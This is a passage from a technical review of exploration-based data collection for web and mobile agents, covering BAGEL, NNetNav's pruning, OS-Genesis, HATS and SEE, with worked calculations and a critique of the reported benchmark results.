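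On ToolQA, instruction-first collection beat trajectory-first collection by only 1.1 points. Without the loop, instruction-first demonstrations hurt performance and trajectory-first ones made no difference. Proposing questions may be easier on ToolQA because the prompt already lists the tools and names the databases, which cover flights, coffee, Airbnb and Yelp, so a model can think of a question about Airbnb prices without opening anything.

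### Learning which actions work

A language model can usually interpret an instruction to choose a date, but it has to try a date field to learn whether the field accepts typed text or only clicks in a calendar. Demonstrations from the same page can supply that information. The agent attempted fewer invalid actions, which is one sign that they did.

Murty and colleagues counted execution failures, such as typing into a checkbox or calling a tool with the wrong syntax. On choose-date, the average number of failures fell from 1.3 to 0.1, which is the thirteenfold reduction reported in the paper's abstract. It fell from 3.0 to 0.6 on the flight-booking page and from 3.0 to 1.9 on ToolQA. Each failure requires at least one more call to the model, so reducing failures also made the agent faster.

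Valid actions are not always the right ones. On the flight-booking page, failures fell by 80%, but the average reward rose only from 5% to 15%. Trajectories on this page take 8 to 20 steps, so some exceed the 15-step limit. Murty and colleagues think further progress would need better long-range planning.

Murty and colleagues also tested on ToolQA whether the instructions in the demonstrations mattered. The agent scored 42.2 with the normal trajectory-first demonstrations, 41.4 when the instructions were shuffled among the three retrieved demonstrations, and 40.9 with no demonstrations. Three demonstrations chosen at random lowered the score to 38.0. Relevance to the question therefore mattered more than correct pairing. These differences are small, though, and shuffling instructions among similar questions leaves some pairs nearly right. Mismatched pairs might also do more harm when an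 agent is trained on thousands of them than when three appear in its prompt.

### What gets lost

Repeated rounds can lose useful discoveries. In the choose-date run, the first trajectory contained evidence that "Next" does nothing in December. The final demonstration goes straight to October without using that button. It is a better example of choosing a date, but an agent that reads it won't learn where the calendar ends. Li and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the original actions.

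Re-execution also puts long tasks at a disadvantage. If the agent gets each action right 90% of the time, it completes a one-click task in 90% of attempts but a five-action task in only 59%. Starring an email can take one click, while *BAGEL*'s demonstration of replying to one takes five actions. Even if exploration found both tasks equally often, re-execution would succeed more often at starring.

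The finished data is skewed in a way that fits this. Murty and colleagues sorted the email and social-media demonstrations by hand into kinds of task, such as reply, forward, delete and star. They grouped the ToolQA demonstrations by the tools used. Starring was the most common task on the email page, and looking up authors and papers in a citation graph was the most common on ToolQA. There was also a long tail of other tasks, some elaborate. In one, the agent looks up the co-authors of two researchers and runs a line of Python to find the names on both lists.

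The loop may not have caused the skew. The paper shows the distribution only for finished demonstrations, so the explorer may have favored stars and graphs from the start. Murty and colleagues hypothesize that more diverse starting trajectories would improve all of the results, and note that every flight *BAGEL* booked was in December. Counting the kinds of task before the first round and after the last would show how much the loop adds to the skew.

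The tasks can also differ from what users ask for in ways that these categories don't capture. On the search-engine page, *BAGEL* produced instructions such as "Search for cars, then visit the second search result". A benchmark task asks for the ninth result, for example, which requires working out how many results fit on a page and going to the right page. The demonstrations improved the score there by only 5 points. In ToolQA's domain of machine-learning papers, the benchmark questions have specific numbers as answers, while *BAGEL* tended to generate questions such as what the different approaches to computing graph similarity are. No version of the agent answered any of the benchmark's questions in that domain correctly. The generated question is natural and the tools can answer it, so neither the labeler nor the filter had a reason to reject it.

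This takes a lot of computation. A trajectory can be 15 actions long, and each further round can add another 15. On MiniWoB++, every action needs at least two model calls, one to write it and one to turn it into a browser command. The labeler also runs only after an episode ends, so an explorer that goes wrong on the third action can continue for another twelve. *NNetNav*, the later method behind the best results in Murty's thesis, gives its explorer a persona and checks during the episode whether the episode is worth continuing.

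## When should an unpromising rollout be stopped?

A bad episode on one of *BAGEL*'s small pages wastes at most 15 actions, but an episode on a full website may last up to 40. *NNetscape Navigator* (Murty, Bahdanau and Manning, 2024), the first version of the NNetNav paper, therefore uses what it calls pruning, which runs the labeler and the verifier every four actions and ends the episode as soon as the verifier rejects what the explorer has done so far.

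### An episode with checks

Every episode starts with a website and a persona, a short description of someone who might use the site. Stanford HAI's article *An Open-Source AI Agent for Doing Tasks on the Web* (2025) gives the example of an investor who is active on an investing forum. Each WebArena site has 16 types of persona. The prompt asks the explorer to simulate a task that the persona might perform and to take at least four actions, after which it can stop at any point, up to a limit of 40.

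The explorer receives the short summaries of what each action changed as a record of the episode. The labeler and the verifier receive the same summaries and no other information about the episode.

At actions 4, 8, 12 and so on, the labeler writes an instruction g_k for the prefix, meaning everything since the start of the episode. The episode continues past check k only if

s(g_k, τ_≤4k) = 1

If the score is 1, the prefix and its instruction become a demonstration, and the explorer continues from the current page. If the score is 0, the episode ends, but any demonstrations from earlier checks stay in the dataset. One episode can therefore produce several demonstrations, each extending the previous one.

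In the online shop, a persona furnishing a first kitchen might search for an organizer in the first four actions and set a price limit in the next four. The NNetNav dataset contains both "Find a kitchen utensil organizer" and "Find a kitchen utensil organizer within a certain budget". These two instructions could well come from two checks of the same episode.

Suppose the explorer then opens and closes the sorting menu twice. Murty gave Stanford HAI nearly the same example of behavior that pruning should discourage. But the third check covers all 12 actions, so the labeler can reuse its second instruction, which the episode still fulfills, and the verifier may well accept it. If the explorer had started with the sorting menu, the labeler would have had nothing to describe. The check is therefore better at catching unproductive actions at the start of an episode than later on.

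### The case for nameable beginnings

Murty and colleagues base pruning on the assumption that complex instructions usually break down into simpler ones. Booking a flight, for example, includes "Search for flights from SFO", then "Search for flights from SFO to BOS", then "Book the cheapest flight", each of which a person might ask for. If every meaningful long task has meaningful beginnings, then an episode whose beginning has no meaning can't become a meaningful task, and stopping it loses nothing.

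The check tests something narrower than this. As in *BAGEL*, the labeler has to guess a user's instruction, so it always produces one. Even a single click can be correctly labeled "Open the account page." The verifier is prompted to judge whether the actions fulfill the label, but not whether anyone would want the task done or whether it could lead to a larger one. As a result, the check can pass an episode of pointless but successful clicks, and is more likely to reject one with failed clicks.

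The MiniWoB++ results fit this reading. There, 65% of episodes ended at the first check, which Murty and colleagues attribute to actions that failed to execute. Detecting these failures is useful, but it doesn't require a theory of sub-tasks.

One possible improvement is to let the labeler reject a rollout. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, the labeler can label a robot's rollout "Nothing" if the robot did nothing meaningful. The agent improved less without that option, because idle rollouts then became training examples of success. NNetNav's labeler has no such option, so the verifier alone has to filter out every empty episode.

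### What stopping saves

If a prefix passes each check with probability p, independently of the others, the average length of an episode is

4 × (1 + p + p² + … + p⁹) = 4 × (1 − p¹⁰) / (1 − p)

The number of demonstrations per episode is the sum of p, p² and so on up to p¹⁰.

| Chance of passing a check | Average actions | Episodes reaching the last four actions | Demonstrations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
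| 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 17.9 | 13% | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 32.1 | 63% | 7.6 |
| 1 (nothing pruned) | 40 | 100% | 10 |

A value of 0.8 is realistic for WebArena. With it, 59% of episodes would end by the fourth check, close to the figure of over 60% that Murty and colleagues report were pruned after 16 actions. The average episode then takes 17.9 actions instead of 40, or 55% fewer.

The saving in computation is smaller because the checks also need model calls. If each action takes two calls (one to choose it and one to summarize the change) and each check takes another two, an average pruned episode needs about 45 calls. A full 40-action episode with a single label at the end needs 82, so pruning saves 46%. The actual saving may be lower, since the explorer can stop by itself and some pruned episodes would have ended before 40 actions anyway.

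Pruning is useful only if it tends to stop the bad episodes. With a budget of 10,000 actions, an explorer without pruning completes 250 full episodes. With pruning at p = 0.8, it starts 560 episodes, but only about 75 reach the last four actions. If good and bad episodes were equally likely to pass, pruning would replace most of the long episodes with short ones without improving quality.

The result is different if promising episodes are more likely to pass the checks than aimless ones. Suppose 20% of episodes are promising and pass each check with probability 0.95, while the other 80% are aimless and pass with probability 0.5. Without pruning, 10,000 actions produce 50 full-length promising episodes. With pruning, the average length falls to 12.8 actions, so the same 10,000 actions cover about 780 episodes. About 98 promising ones reach the last four actions, nearly twice as many as without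 pruning.

Storing a demonstration at every successful check also fills the dataset with short tasks. At p = 0.8, 55% of the demonstrations have 12 actions or fewer, and 3% have the full 40. Some of these short tasks end before the work is finished. For example, one instruction asks the agent to add two products to a shop's catalog "and then start the process of adding a new customer". Hardly anyone would ask for only the start of that process. Most likely, a check happened while the explorer was still filling in the customer's details.

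### Tasks that start badly

The first few actions of some worthwhile tasks are hard to label with an instruction. Suppose a user wants to buy the best-reviewed organizer under $25. The agent opens one product, reads its reviews, goes back and opens another. It adds nothing to the cart until the last few actions. After four actions, the summaries describe an agent that looked at one product and left it, and the labeler has to guess what instruction those actions would have fulfilled.

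If each of the first three prefixes passes with probability 0.5, the task passes all three checks only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Pruning partly makes up for this by shortening episodes to an average of 17.9 actions, so the same budget covers 2.24 times as many episodes. The explorer would still complete this task only 28% as often as it would without pruning (0.125 × 2.24). A task needs to pass all its checks at least 45% of the time to benefit from pruning.

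Several other kinds of task have the same problem:

- searching three menus for a setting that turns out to be in the fourth
- reading several reports of a software bug before commenting on one
- filling in a long form that saves nothing until the last click
- making a mistake, noticing it and going back

Early stopping may remove few fact-gathering tasks and long forms in practice. The dataset includes an instruction to investigate an issue in one software project and determine its relevance to another, which requires gathering facts. It also includes an instruction to create a product with a name, stock number, price and start date, so at least some long forms survived pruning. The labeler also assigns instructions to half-finished work, which helps these episodes survive. Nobody has reported what the pruned episodes would have become, so the actual survival rates are unknown.

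Checking less often would help rollouts that start slowly, because a 12-action task is checked three times at intervals of four actions but only twice at intervals of six. The verifier is prompted for a score from 1 to 5, but the formulas use 0 or 1, so a cutoff must convert the first into the second, and a higher cutoff ends more episodes.

A strict cutoff can do harm that doesn't show up in the success rate. In robot planning, *SLAP* (2025) uses random rollouts to decide which shortcuts between steps of a plan are worth learning, and discards those that the rollouts reach too rarely. Raising the cutoff from 5% to 30% discarded more shortcuts and increased the average plan length from 178 to 333, but the robot succeeded every time in both cases.

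Exempting some episodes from pruning is the direct way to find out what it discards. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses a model to predict the outcomes of reinforcement learning rollouts and stops those it can predict confidently. In one configuration, a quarter of the rollouts in each group must run to the end regardless, so some rewards don't depend on the predictions. NNetNav could exempt one episode in ten at random. The average length would rise from 17.9 to 20.1 actions, and the exempt episodes would show how often a prefix that pruning would reject leads to a good demonstration.

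Another option is to prune after exploring. *WebSynthesis* (2025) searches for ways to complete a task in a simulated website, where a model predicts each next page. After the search, it removes redundant branches, such as a query for "bus stop near Carnegie Mellon University" that follows one for "bus stop near CMU". It also makes training examples out of wrong turns, in which the agent recognizes that an action didn't work and goes back. Pruning afterward saves no computation during the search, but it gives a branch that starts badly the chance to finish.

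A program can also stop a rollout without treating it as a failure. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training search agents, estimates a value for trajectories that it had to cut short instead of giving them zero reward. The best variant used half of that value early in training and the full value later. NNetNav similarly keeps the demonstrations from earlier checks, but an episode that fails its first check yields no demonstrations.

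### Does pruning make a better agent?

In the controlled comparison from the opening section, NNetNav data outperformed instruction-first data on both benchmarks, and the hybrid (NNetNav's instructions with new trajectories) fell in between. The WebArena results by site make this ranking seem less certain.

| Success rate (%) | Untrained | Instruction-first | Hybrid | NNetNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
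| Shop | 3.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Shop's admin panel | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Forum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code host | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Map | 0 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 28.5 |
| All sites | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Of the five sites, NNetNav outperformed instruction-first data only on the map. The map examples in the dataset are requests for walking, cycling or driving directions, which are much alike and don't require going deep into a site. The agent completed no tasks on the code host, even though pruning is meant to make long exploration practical and should help on a site with nested projects, issues and merge requests.

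The percentages also seem to come from small numbers of tasks. Three differently trained agents all scored 4.2% on the admin panel, which is one task in 24. The code host's 4.5% is one in 22, and the map's 28.5% is close to four in 14. Murty and colleagues describe WebArena as having 812 tasks, but these figures would fit a test on about a hundred. If so, the 1.2-point gap between the hybrid and NNetNav is a single task, whereas on the full benchmark it would be about ten.

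The MiniWoB++ table also contains a discrepancy, listing a mean reward of 0.36 for the hybrid when its eight task scores average 0.46. If the task scores are correct, NNetNav's lead over the hybrid shrinks from 12 points to about 2.5, or four successful episodes out of 160. The hybrid was much better at looking up entries in a phone book (0.55 against 0.20), and NNetNav was much better at using an autocomplete field (0.70 against 0.35). NNetNav's lead over instruction-first data remains, and most of it comes from one login page, where the instruction-first agent always failed and NNetNav's always succeeded.

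Murty and colleagues suspect that WebArena's pass-or-fail scoring misses partial progress. They had GPT-4o, a larger model than the one that collected the data, grade each attempt from 1 to 5. The average grade was 1.19 for the untrained agent, 1.28 for instruction-first data, 1.87 for the hybrid and 2.05 for NNetNav. NNetNav also scored higher than instruction-first data on every site, including the forum and the code host. But 2.05 out of 5 is still low, and a language model's grade is weaker evidence than a completed task.

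None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pruning. NNetNav differs from the instruction-first method in its explorer, labeling and pruning, and the hybrid uses instructions from pruned episodes. Isolating the effect would require running NNetNav without the stopping rule for the same total number of actions. That run should still label every fourth prefix, because otherwise the pruned version would also benefit from more and shorter demonstrations.

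*Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind for mathematical reasoning. Its search grows a tree of possible solutions with a fixed number of simulations per problem, and the experiment changed only whether the search pruned the tree. With pruning, the model reached a lower training loss and did better on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. However, this pruning removes near-duplicates so that the search doesn't keep expanding paraphrases of the same idea. NNetNav never compares episodes with each other, so it would keep twenty episodes of the same search for an organizer. The result supports using the simulation budget on unfamiliar branches, but it doesn't show whether ending unpromising episodes helps.

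### Rewriting the record

The accepted trajectories aren't yet ready for training, because the explorer wrote its reason before each action, when the instruction didn't exist yet. Murty and colleagues therefore run a second program over these trajectories after exploration and pruning have finished.

This program first adds the stop action with which a WebArena agent is supposed to finish. If the user asked a question, this action must contain the answer, which a language model guesses from the instruction and the final page. This works when the answer is on that page, such as the price of a single product. If the instruction was to compare the prices of three products, the final page may show only one of them, and the model has to leave the others out or make them up. This again puts fact-gathering tasks at a disadvantage, even if they passed every check.

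The program then rewrites the steps. In the first version of NNetNav, a model receives the instruction, one recorded page and the action taken there, and writes a new reason for that action. In the revised version, the model chooses a new action.

In the shop explorer's detour through the sale page, "Kitchen" will probably replace "Sale" as the action on the front page. On the sale page, the model may search for an organizer instead of going back. Each step would then pair a page with a sensible action.

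When the steps are read in order, though, clicking "Kitchen" now appears to open the sale page. This mostly doesn't affect training, because each step is a separate example and the agent doesn't have to predict the next page. But on WebArena, each example also includes a list of the earlier actions. If the list uses the new actions, it includes a click on "Kitchen" that doesn't match the sale page the agent sees. The old actions are accurate but include a detour that the trained agent should rarely make.

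The new actions also lose the main guarantee of exploring first. Unlike the old actions, which the explorer carried out, they have never been tried, so the verifier has not judged their results. If the search field on the sale page is broken, the model choosing the action cannot detect this, and the agent will learn to use the broken field.

New reasons can introduce errors even if the actions stay the same. The model that writes them is given only the current page, without the earlier steps. But one example in its prompt encourages it to make up a history, because it begins "Since my previous attempt to click the 'Go' button failed", which nobody could know from the current page alone.

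*WebClipper* (2026), which shortens the trajectories of web agents, normally rewrites only some of the agent's thoughts and takes the context into account. When the researchers rewrote every thought without showing the model the history, performance collapsed. NNetNav is probably less vulnerable to this problem because its training examples include earlier actions but not earlier thoughts, so a false reason at one step doesn't carry over into the next.

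### A small model that explores for itself

In the comparison above, GPT-4o-mini collected the data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from it, so some of the improvement could come from imitating a stronger model. Murty and colleagues also had the Llama model do every step itself, from exploring to verifying, and then trained it on the results.

They expected it to produce fewer useful episodes and raised the number from 50 to 200 per website. The 1,000 episodes yielded 302 demonstrations, so at least 698 produced none. If every accepted prefix counted as a demonstration and every check had the same pass rate, that rate was about 0.23, and the average episode ended after five actions. Most of the savings would then come from the first check.

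Training on those 302 demonstrations raised the model's success rate on WebArena from 1.0% to 5.3%. Success rose from 3.8% to 15.4% on the shopping site and from 0% to 7.1% on the map site, but stayed at zero on the other three sites. The overall gain was about two thirds of the gain from training on GPT-4o-mini's demonstrations.

The small model had no stronger model to copy, so its gain must come from what it found on the websites or from the selection of its better attempts. A model that completes 1% of tasks could also be failing because it writes actions in the wrong format or doesn't finish with a stop action, and a few hundred correct examples might fix that without teaching it much about the shop. Training the same model on 302 unfiltered trajectories, with the same stop actions added, would show how much the selection contributed.

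## What does trying every control on a screen discover?

*NNetNav*'s labeler has to find a purpose in at least four consecutive actions. In function discovery, a program instead operates controls one by one and records what each does, and a model then suggests what each action could be useful for. Sun, Cheng and colleagues use function discovery in their OS-Genesis pipeline to collect training data for agents on Android phones and the web.

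### One action, two screenshots

As Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, describe it, rules do almost all of the exploring. In an Android emulator or a Chrome browser, a program finds elements that it can click, type into or scroll, and operates them. It calls a language model, GPT-4o, only to fill in text fields, so a search box gets a plausible query instead of random letters. Each step yields a triple:

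⟨s_pre, a, s_post⟩

Here a is the action, and s_pre and s_post are the screenshots before and after it. Each action gets its own label, so the steps don't have to form a sensible sequence. If the program opens the kitchen department, goes back and clicks on "Account", nobody needs to find a goal that connects the three actions.

Trying each control once takes relatively few actions. Suppose the online shop has 200 distinct pages with 46 controls each, or 9,200 controls in total. Even if the program had to make three known clicks to get back to the right page each time, it would need only 36,800 actions. The uniform random policy needed about 297,000 three-click episodes for a 95% chance of reaching the returns form once.

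It is unclear how systematic the traversal was. In the main text, Sun and colleagues describe the program as "systematically traversing" the elements, but in an appendix they compare the process to a person trying random ones. In their code repository, OS-Copilot's *OS-Genesis*, they call the collection scripts random walks. On an unchanging page with 46 controls, a program that picks at random needs about 203 clicks on average to try them all, while one that keeps a list needs 46. They also don't report what share of the controls the program tried, so its function coverage is unknown.

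### From a dropdown menu to a task

Sun and colleagues give the example of a click that opens a dropdown menu. Suppose the menu sets the reminder sound in a calendar app's settings. The program clicks on it and saves the two screenshots, the first with a red box around the menu.

The labeler, again GPT-4o, receives the screenshots, the type of action and the name of the app. It first writes a low-level instruction for the click, such as "click the dropdown to display options". It then writes a high-level instruction for a larger task that could include the click, based on what someone could do next. The paper's example is "configure application settings", which doesn't name a setting. But the actual prompt calls for specifics such as file names and times, so for the calendar the labeler might write "Set the reminder sound to Bell."

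GPT-4o now tries to carry out this instruction. It might open the calendar's settings, scroll down, open the menu and select "Bell". This second rollout, not the original click, becomes the training trajectory. A reward model scores it from 1 to 5, and trajectories with higher scores are sampled more often during training.

The agent trains on each step of the rollout in two ways. The first is meant to teach planning, so the agent gets the high-level instruction and has to produce a low-level instruction and an action. The second is meant to teach execution, so the agent gets the low-level instruction and has to produce only the action.

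Hindsight labeling therefore covers only the single click. "Click the dropdown to display options" describes what the program did, but the program never selected a sound, so "Set the reminder sound to Bell" is a guess about what it could have done. "Bell" might require a paid subscription, or the phone might be blocking the app's notifications. The NNetNav paper argues that a retroactive instruction is feasible by definition, but that argument applies only to the first instruction.

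In this respect, OS-Genesis is closer to instruction-first collection than BAGEL or NNetNav is. But the model proposing the task can start from any screen the traversal reached, and its input shows how one control on that screen responds.

The second rollout can also fail when the task is feasible. The high-level instruction states a goal but not always the steps, so GPT-4o may have to find the dropdown menu itself. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AndroidWorld, it completed 23.70% of the tasks. It may do better on the synthetic tasks, many of which are probably easier, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete trajectories are a large proportion of the data. They keep these trajectories because a failed attempt can still contain useful steps. A guessed task that is infeasible can therefore also enter the training data, though its low score should make it appear less often.

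### How well the trained agents did

Sun and colleagues compared OS-Genesis with two other ways of getting tasks. In the task-driven method, GPT-4o was given the first screen of an app or website and some example tasks, then proposed new tasks and attempted them. Self-instruction added tasks that GPT-4o wrote from three earlier ones chosen at random. OS-Genesis and the task-driven method each supplied 1,000 trajectories, and self-instruction added 500 to the task-driven set, for a total of 1,500. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters.

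| Success rate (%) | Untrained | Task-driven | With self-instruction | OS-Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 0.89 | 6.25 | 9.82 | 17.41 |
| WebArena, all sites | 7.47 | 7.05 | 5.39 | 10.79 |
| Shop | 12.50 | 8.93 | 8.93 | 7.14 |
| Shop's admin panel | 7.02 | 7.02 | 1.76 | 8.77 |
| Forum | 6.25 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 15.63 |
| Code host | 6.35 | 6.35 | 4.84 | 15.87 |
| Map | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 5.00 |

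On AndroidWorld, OS-Genesis clearly outperformed self-instruction while using less data. It led by 7.6 points, or between eight and nine of the 112 tasks that Sun and colleagues used. With two models from another family, InternVL2, it led by 8 and 11.6 points.

The WebArena result is weaker. To save money, Sun and colleagues ran each of the benchmark's 241 task templates only once. The OS-Genesis agent completed 26 of them, compared with 18 for the untrained model and 17 for the task-driven one. Nearly all the improvement came from the forum and the code host. On the shopping site, based on the reported percentages, OS-Genesis completed about four of 56 tasks, compared with seven for the untrained model. On the map site, OS-Genesis did no better than the untrained model and worse than self-instruction.

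The ranking on individual sites also depends on the model. On the code host, OS-Genesis more than doubled the success rate of Qwen2-VL-7B. But the smaller InternVL2 model did better with task-driven data than with OS-Genesis data (9.52% against 7.94%), and the larger one did better with self-instruction (7.94% against 6.35%). Each of these reversals is a difference of 1.6 points, or one task in 63, so they may be due to chance. The deficit on the shop may be too.

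The web trajectories from OS-Genesis averaged 4.46 steps, about half the 8.74 steps of the task-driven ones. On phones, the two methods' trajectories were nearly the same length (5.60 and 5.64 steps). The web difference could arise because a model looking at one click tends to propose a task that takes only a few more steps, but since phones showed almost no difference, the cause may be the websites or how GPT-4o attempted the tasks.

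All of these tests used apps and websites that the program had explored. AndroidControl is a better test of whether the training transfers, because the program had explored only 20 of its 833 apps. Given only the overall goal, Qwen2-VL-7B chose the right action in 44.54% of steps after training on OS-Genesis data and in 39.36% after training on self-instruction data. With an instruction for each step, the figures were 74.17% and 71.51%. The advantage persists in unfamiliar apps, but it is smaller than the AndroidWorld results might suggest. None of the experiments involved desktop software.

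A later test found a smaller advantage on AndroidWorld as well. *HATS* ran the released OS-Genesis weights on all 116 tasks in its own emulators and built its own versions of the two competing datasets. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it reports 11.50% with OS-Genesis and 10.43% with task-driven data, a gap of about one task. The gap was still wide with the larger InternVL2 model, at 14.81% against 3.48%. GPT-4o's score instead rose from 23.70% in the OS-Genesis paper to 45.22% in *HATS*, so the test conditions must have differed considerably.

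### Against instructions written by people

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's guesses about what someone might want make worse training data than real people's requests. They had GPT-4o attempt 500 human-written tasks from the AndroidControl training set, chosen to match the apps in AndroidWorld, and trained Qwen2-VL-7B and the larger InternVL2 model on the resulting trajectories. Training on an equal number of OS-Genesis trajectories produced better agents.

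Sun and colleagues explain that human-written tasks sometimes don't fit the state of the environment, and that a model may misunderstand what the writer meant. For example, a person whose phone had a recording from Tuesday might have written "Delete the recording from Tuesday", and GPT-4o would then search for it on an emulator that has no such recording. An OS-Genesis instruction is more likely to be feasible because the labeler saw the emulator's own files.

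The experiment therefore shows the value of writing instructions in the environment where an agent will attempt them, not that people write worse instructions. Asking people to write 500 tasks while looking at the same emulator would be a fairer test. It would also show whether a labeler proposes tasks people would want, which this comparison can't show because the instructions also differ in feasibility.

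Human data worked better when people also performed the tasks. In a separate comparison, OS-Genesis data reached a little over 80% of the average success rate achieved with 1,000 human-recorded trajectories from AndroidControl. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so their results can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that GPT-4o's execution of the tasks limits the data's quality at least as much as the choice of tasks does.

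### Controls that depend on each other

A program that tries one control at a time can miss functions that require several settings at once. Suppose a page has ten independent checkboxes, all initially off. If the program ticks and unticks each box before trying the next, it reaches 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations, including the one where every box is off.

The labeler can make up for some of this because it guesses at a task instead of only describing what happened. If a screenshot of the shop shows a price filter and a material filter, the labeler can propose finding a bamboo organizer under $25, even though the program never used both filters together. The second rollout then tests the combination.

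But the labeler can't easily guess a function that no screenshot shows. For example, the shop might offer gift wrapping only after a customer selects home delivery and ticks "This is a gift". If neither setting changes anything else on the page by itself, the program will record two apparently uninteresting controls. No triple will mention gift wrapping, so a task that uses it will enter the data only if the labeler happens to guess that the option exists or GPT-4o comes across it during another task.

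Other controls have effects that depend on what happened earlier. "Paste" inserts whatever the user last copied, and "Undo" reverses whatever the user last did. The two screenshots show the effect but not the earlier action it depends on. If a labeler sees only one triple, in which "Paste" inserts a phone number, it could conclude that the button is for entering a phone number.

A random walk can also meet a task's preconditions by accident. The program might add a utensil organizer to the cart and open the checkout page thirty clicks later. The labeler receives only the last step, so it doesn't see the organizer being added. It sees a checkout page with one item and writes "Complete the purchase of the utensil organizer in the cart." If the second rollout starts with an empty cart, GPT-4o has to work out that it should add the organizer first.

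Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, counted the steps that different policies needed to find a given share of the core functions listed in the official manual of DingTalk, a workplace app. Random exploration took 105 steps to reach 20% and never reliably reached 60%. A language model choosing the actions took 55 steps to reach 20% and 375 to reach 60%, but did not reliably reach 80%. *SEE*, which combines a language model with a growing map of screens and controls, took 59 steps to reach 20%, 208 to reach 60% and 397 to reach 80%.

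These results come from only one app, and the random policy may differ from the traversal in OS-Genesis. Still, they fit the idea that the first functions are easy to find and the later ones have prerequisites. The language model's early lead over random clicking is large enough to suggest that reading the labels helps from the start.

*SEE* joins recorded transitions into a path through several screens, and a language model writes the instruction from descriptions of those screens. This also avoids guessing a long task from one click. The trajectories average 14.8 steps, compared with 6.4 for OS-Genesis data.

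However, transitions that worked separately may not work in sequence. To decide whether two screens are the same, *SEE* compares the appearance and position of elements in stable areas such as the top and bottom bars. This rule could treat an empty cart and a full one as the same screen, although "Check out" works only in the full one. After each action, a model checks whether the result makes sense. In a sample of about 500 transitions, a separate model judged 9.1% to be wrong with this check and 27.1% without it. If errors were independent, a 9.1% error rate would leave only 24% of 15-step paths without a wrong transition.

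### Searching for confusing controls

*HATS* keeps the idea of acting before labeling but changes which actions the program tries. According to *HATS*, uniform random walks and shallow breadth-first search waste most of their effort: over 70% of the traces collapse into trivial actions such as opening a menu or tapping "back". The paper doesn't explain how its researchers arrived at this figure. They want more of the actions that are easy to misunderstand, and they distinguish three kinds:

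- identical icons with different functions, such as a plus sign whose effect depends on the screen
- actions that work only after certain other steps
- controls that look alike but lead to different results

The program doesn't need to recognize these actions in advance. It treats difficulty in reproducing a trajectory as a sign that the trajectory contains one. *HATS* tests each instruction by having an agent follow it from the state where the labeled part of the recording began. If A is that part and B is the agent's new sequence, the program measures how much of A the agent reproduced:

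R(A, B) = (actions in A that have a match in B) / (actions in A)

If R is below 0.7, or the instruction can't be executed, a model adds missing details to the instruction and the agent tries again. Pairs that pass go into the training data, with B as the trajectory. OS-Genesis can't make this comparison because it has no recorded sequence A; its labeler guesses the larger task from a single step.

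R also determines where the program explores next. The tree search described earlier favors actions with a high average reward, and in *HATS* this reward measures hardness:

r = 1 / (R + 0.01)

An instruction that reproduces every action gets a reward of 0.99, one that just passes at 0.7 gets 1.41, and one that reproduces a fifth of the actions gets 4.8. An instruction that reproduces none gets 100 under the formula, though the program caps very high rewards. The program will therefore return to places where its instructions failed.

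The published *HATS* algorithm calculates this reward after the last attempt to improve the instruction. Every accepted pair then has R of at least 0.7 and a reward of at most 1.41, while most rejected pairs have higher rewards. The search therefore most strongly favors parts of the interface that have not yet produced a training example. This makes sense if a later attempt succeeds. But a button's behavior can also be hard to reproduce because the page changes at random or the agent is incompetent, and the reward doesn't distinguish these causes from useful ambiguity. This is a version of the noisy TV problem, with failed replays in place of unpredictable screens.

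Many attempts probably fail. *HATS* reports an average R of 0.26 for the original instructions, 0.19 after the first round of changes, 0.29 after the second and 0.40 after the third. Even the last average is far below the 0.7 that a pair needs to pass.

Rewarding complete reproduction can also make a natural instruction worse. One labeler wrote "Sort the audio records by date (oldest) in the Audio Recorder app", a plausible user request. The next version also told the agent to long-click on "Record-11", for no apparent reason. If the recorded sequence was opening the filter, choosing the order and long-clicking the recording, the first instruction would have reproduced only two of the three actions. Its R would be 0.67, just below the cutoff, so the program would prompt the labeler to add the long-click.

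Even so, the trained agents improved substantially. With 1,000 trajectories, the same number as OS-Genesis, *HATS* raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 11.50% to 24.35% on AndroidWorld. The smaller InternVL2 model rose from 11.30% to 22.60%, and the larger one from 14.81% to 24.35%. *HATS* took more effort to produce the same amount of data, since each trajectory may require several replays and the rejected pairs also use computation.

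The web comparison is less reliable. *HATS* reports 23.28% for Qwen2-VL-7B on WebArena's code host, map and forum, against 12.81% for OS-Genesis. But the *HATS* figure comes from 395 tasks, while the OS-Genesis figure comes from the original paper, which ran each task template once. The *HATS* researchers used the published figure because they got much lower scores when they tried to reproduce the OS-Genesis results, and they wanted to avoid underestimating the method.

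It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from exploring differently. With the smaller InternVL2 model, *HATS* scored 16.00% when it kept each original instruction and 23.07% after three rounds of changes, while OS-Genesis scored 11.30%. If these scores are comparable, better instructions add about 7 points, and exploration and the other differences between the two methods together add about 5. But the scores may not come from the same tasks, because the component tests used a subset of AndroidWorld. The complete method scored 50.8% in another of those tests.

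The direct evidence about exploration is in the mix of apps in the collected data, not in the agents' performance. Productivity apps, where the other methods did poorly, supplied 46.6% of the *HATS* trajectories and 31.2% of the self-instruction ones. System apps and utilities, which are easier, supplied 18.9% and 30.8%, respectively. The comparison uses self-instruction because the OS-Genesis data has no category labels. Running random exploration with the same replays and the same changes to the instructions would isolate the effect of the hardness reward, but *HATS* doesn't include that experiment.

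## What is gained by refining a task while the agent is still browsing?

OS-Genesis guesses a whole task from a single click, and only a second rollout can show whether the task is possible. *Explorer* instead lets the task change while the agent is browsing. Pahuja and colleagues divide the work among four prompted roles. A proposer is given a website's homepage, writes an abstract task and takes the first action. At every later step, a refiner uses the current page to update the task and pick the next action. When the episode ends, a summarizer acts as the labeler, writing the final instruction from the whole history. A verifier then accepts or rejects the result.

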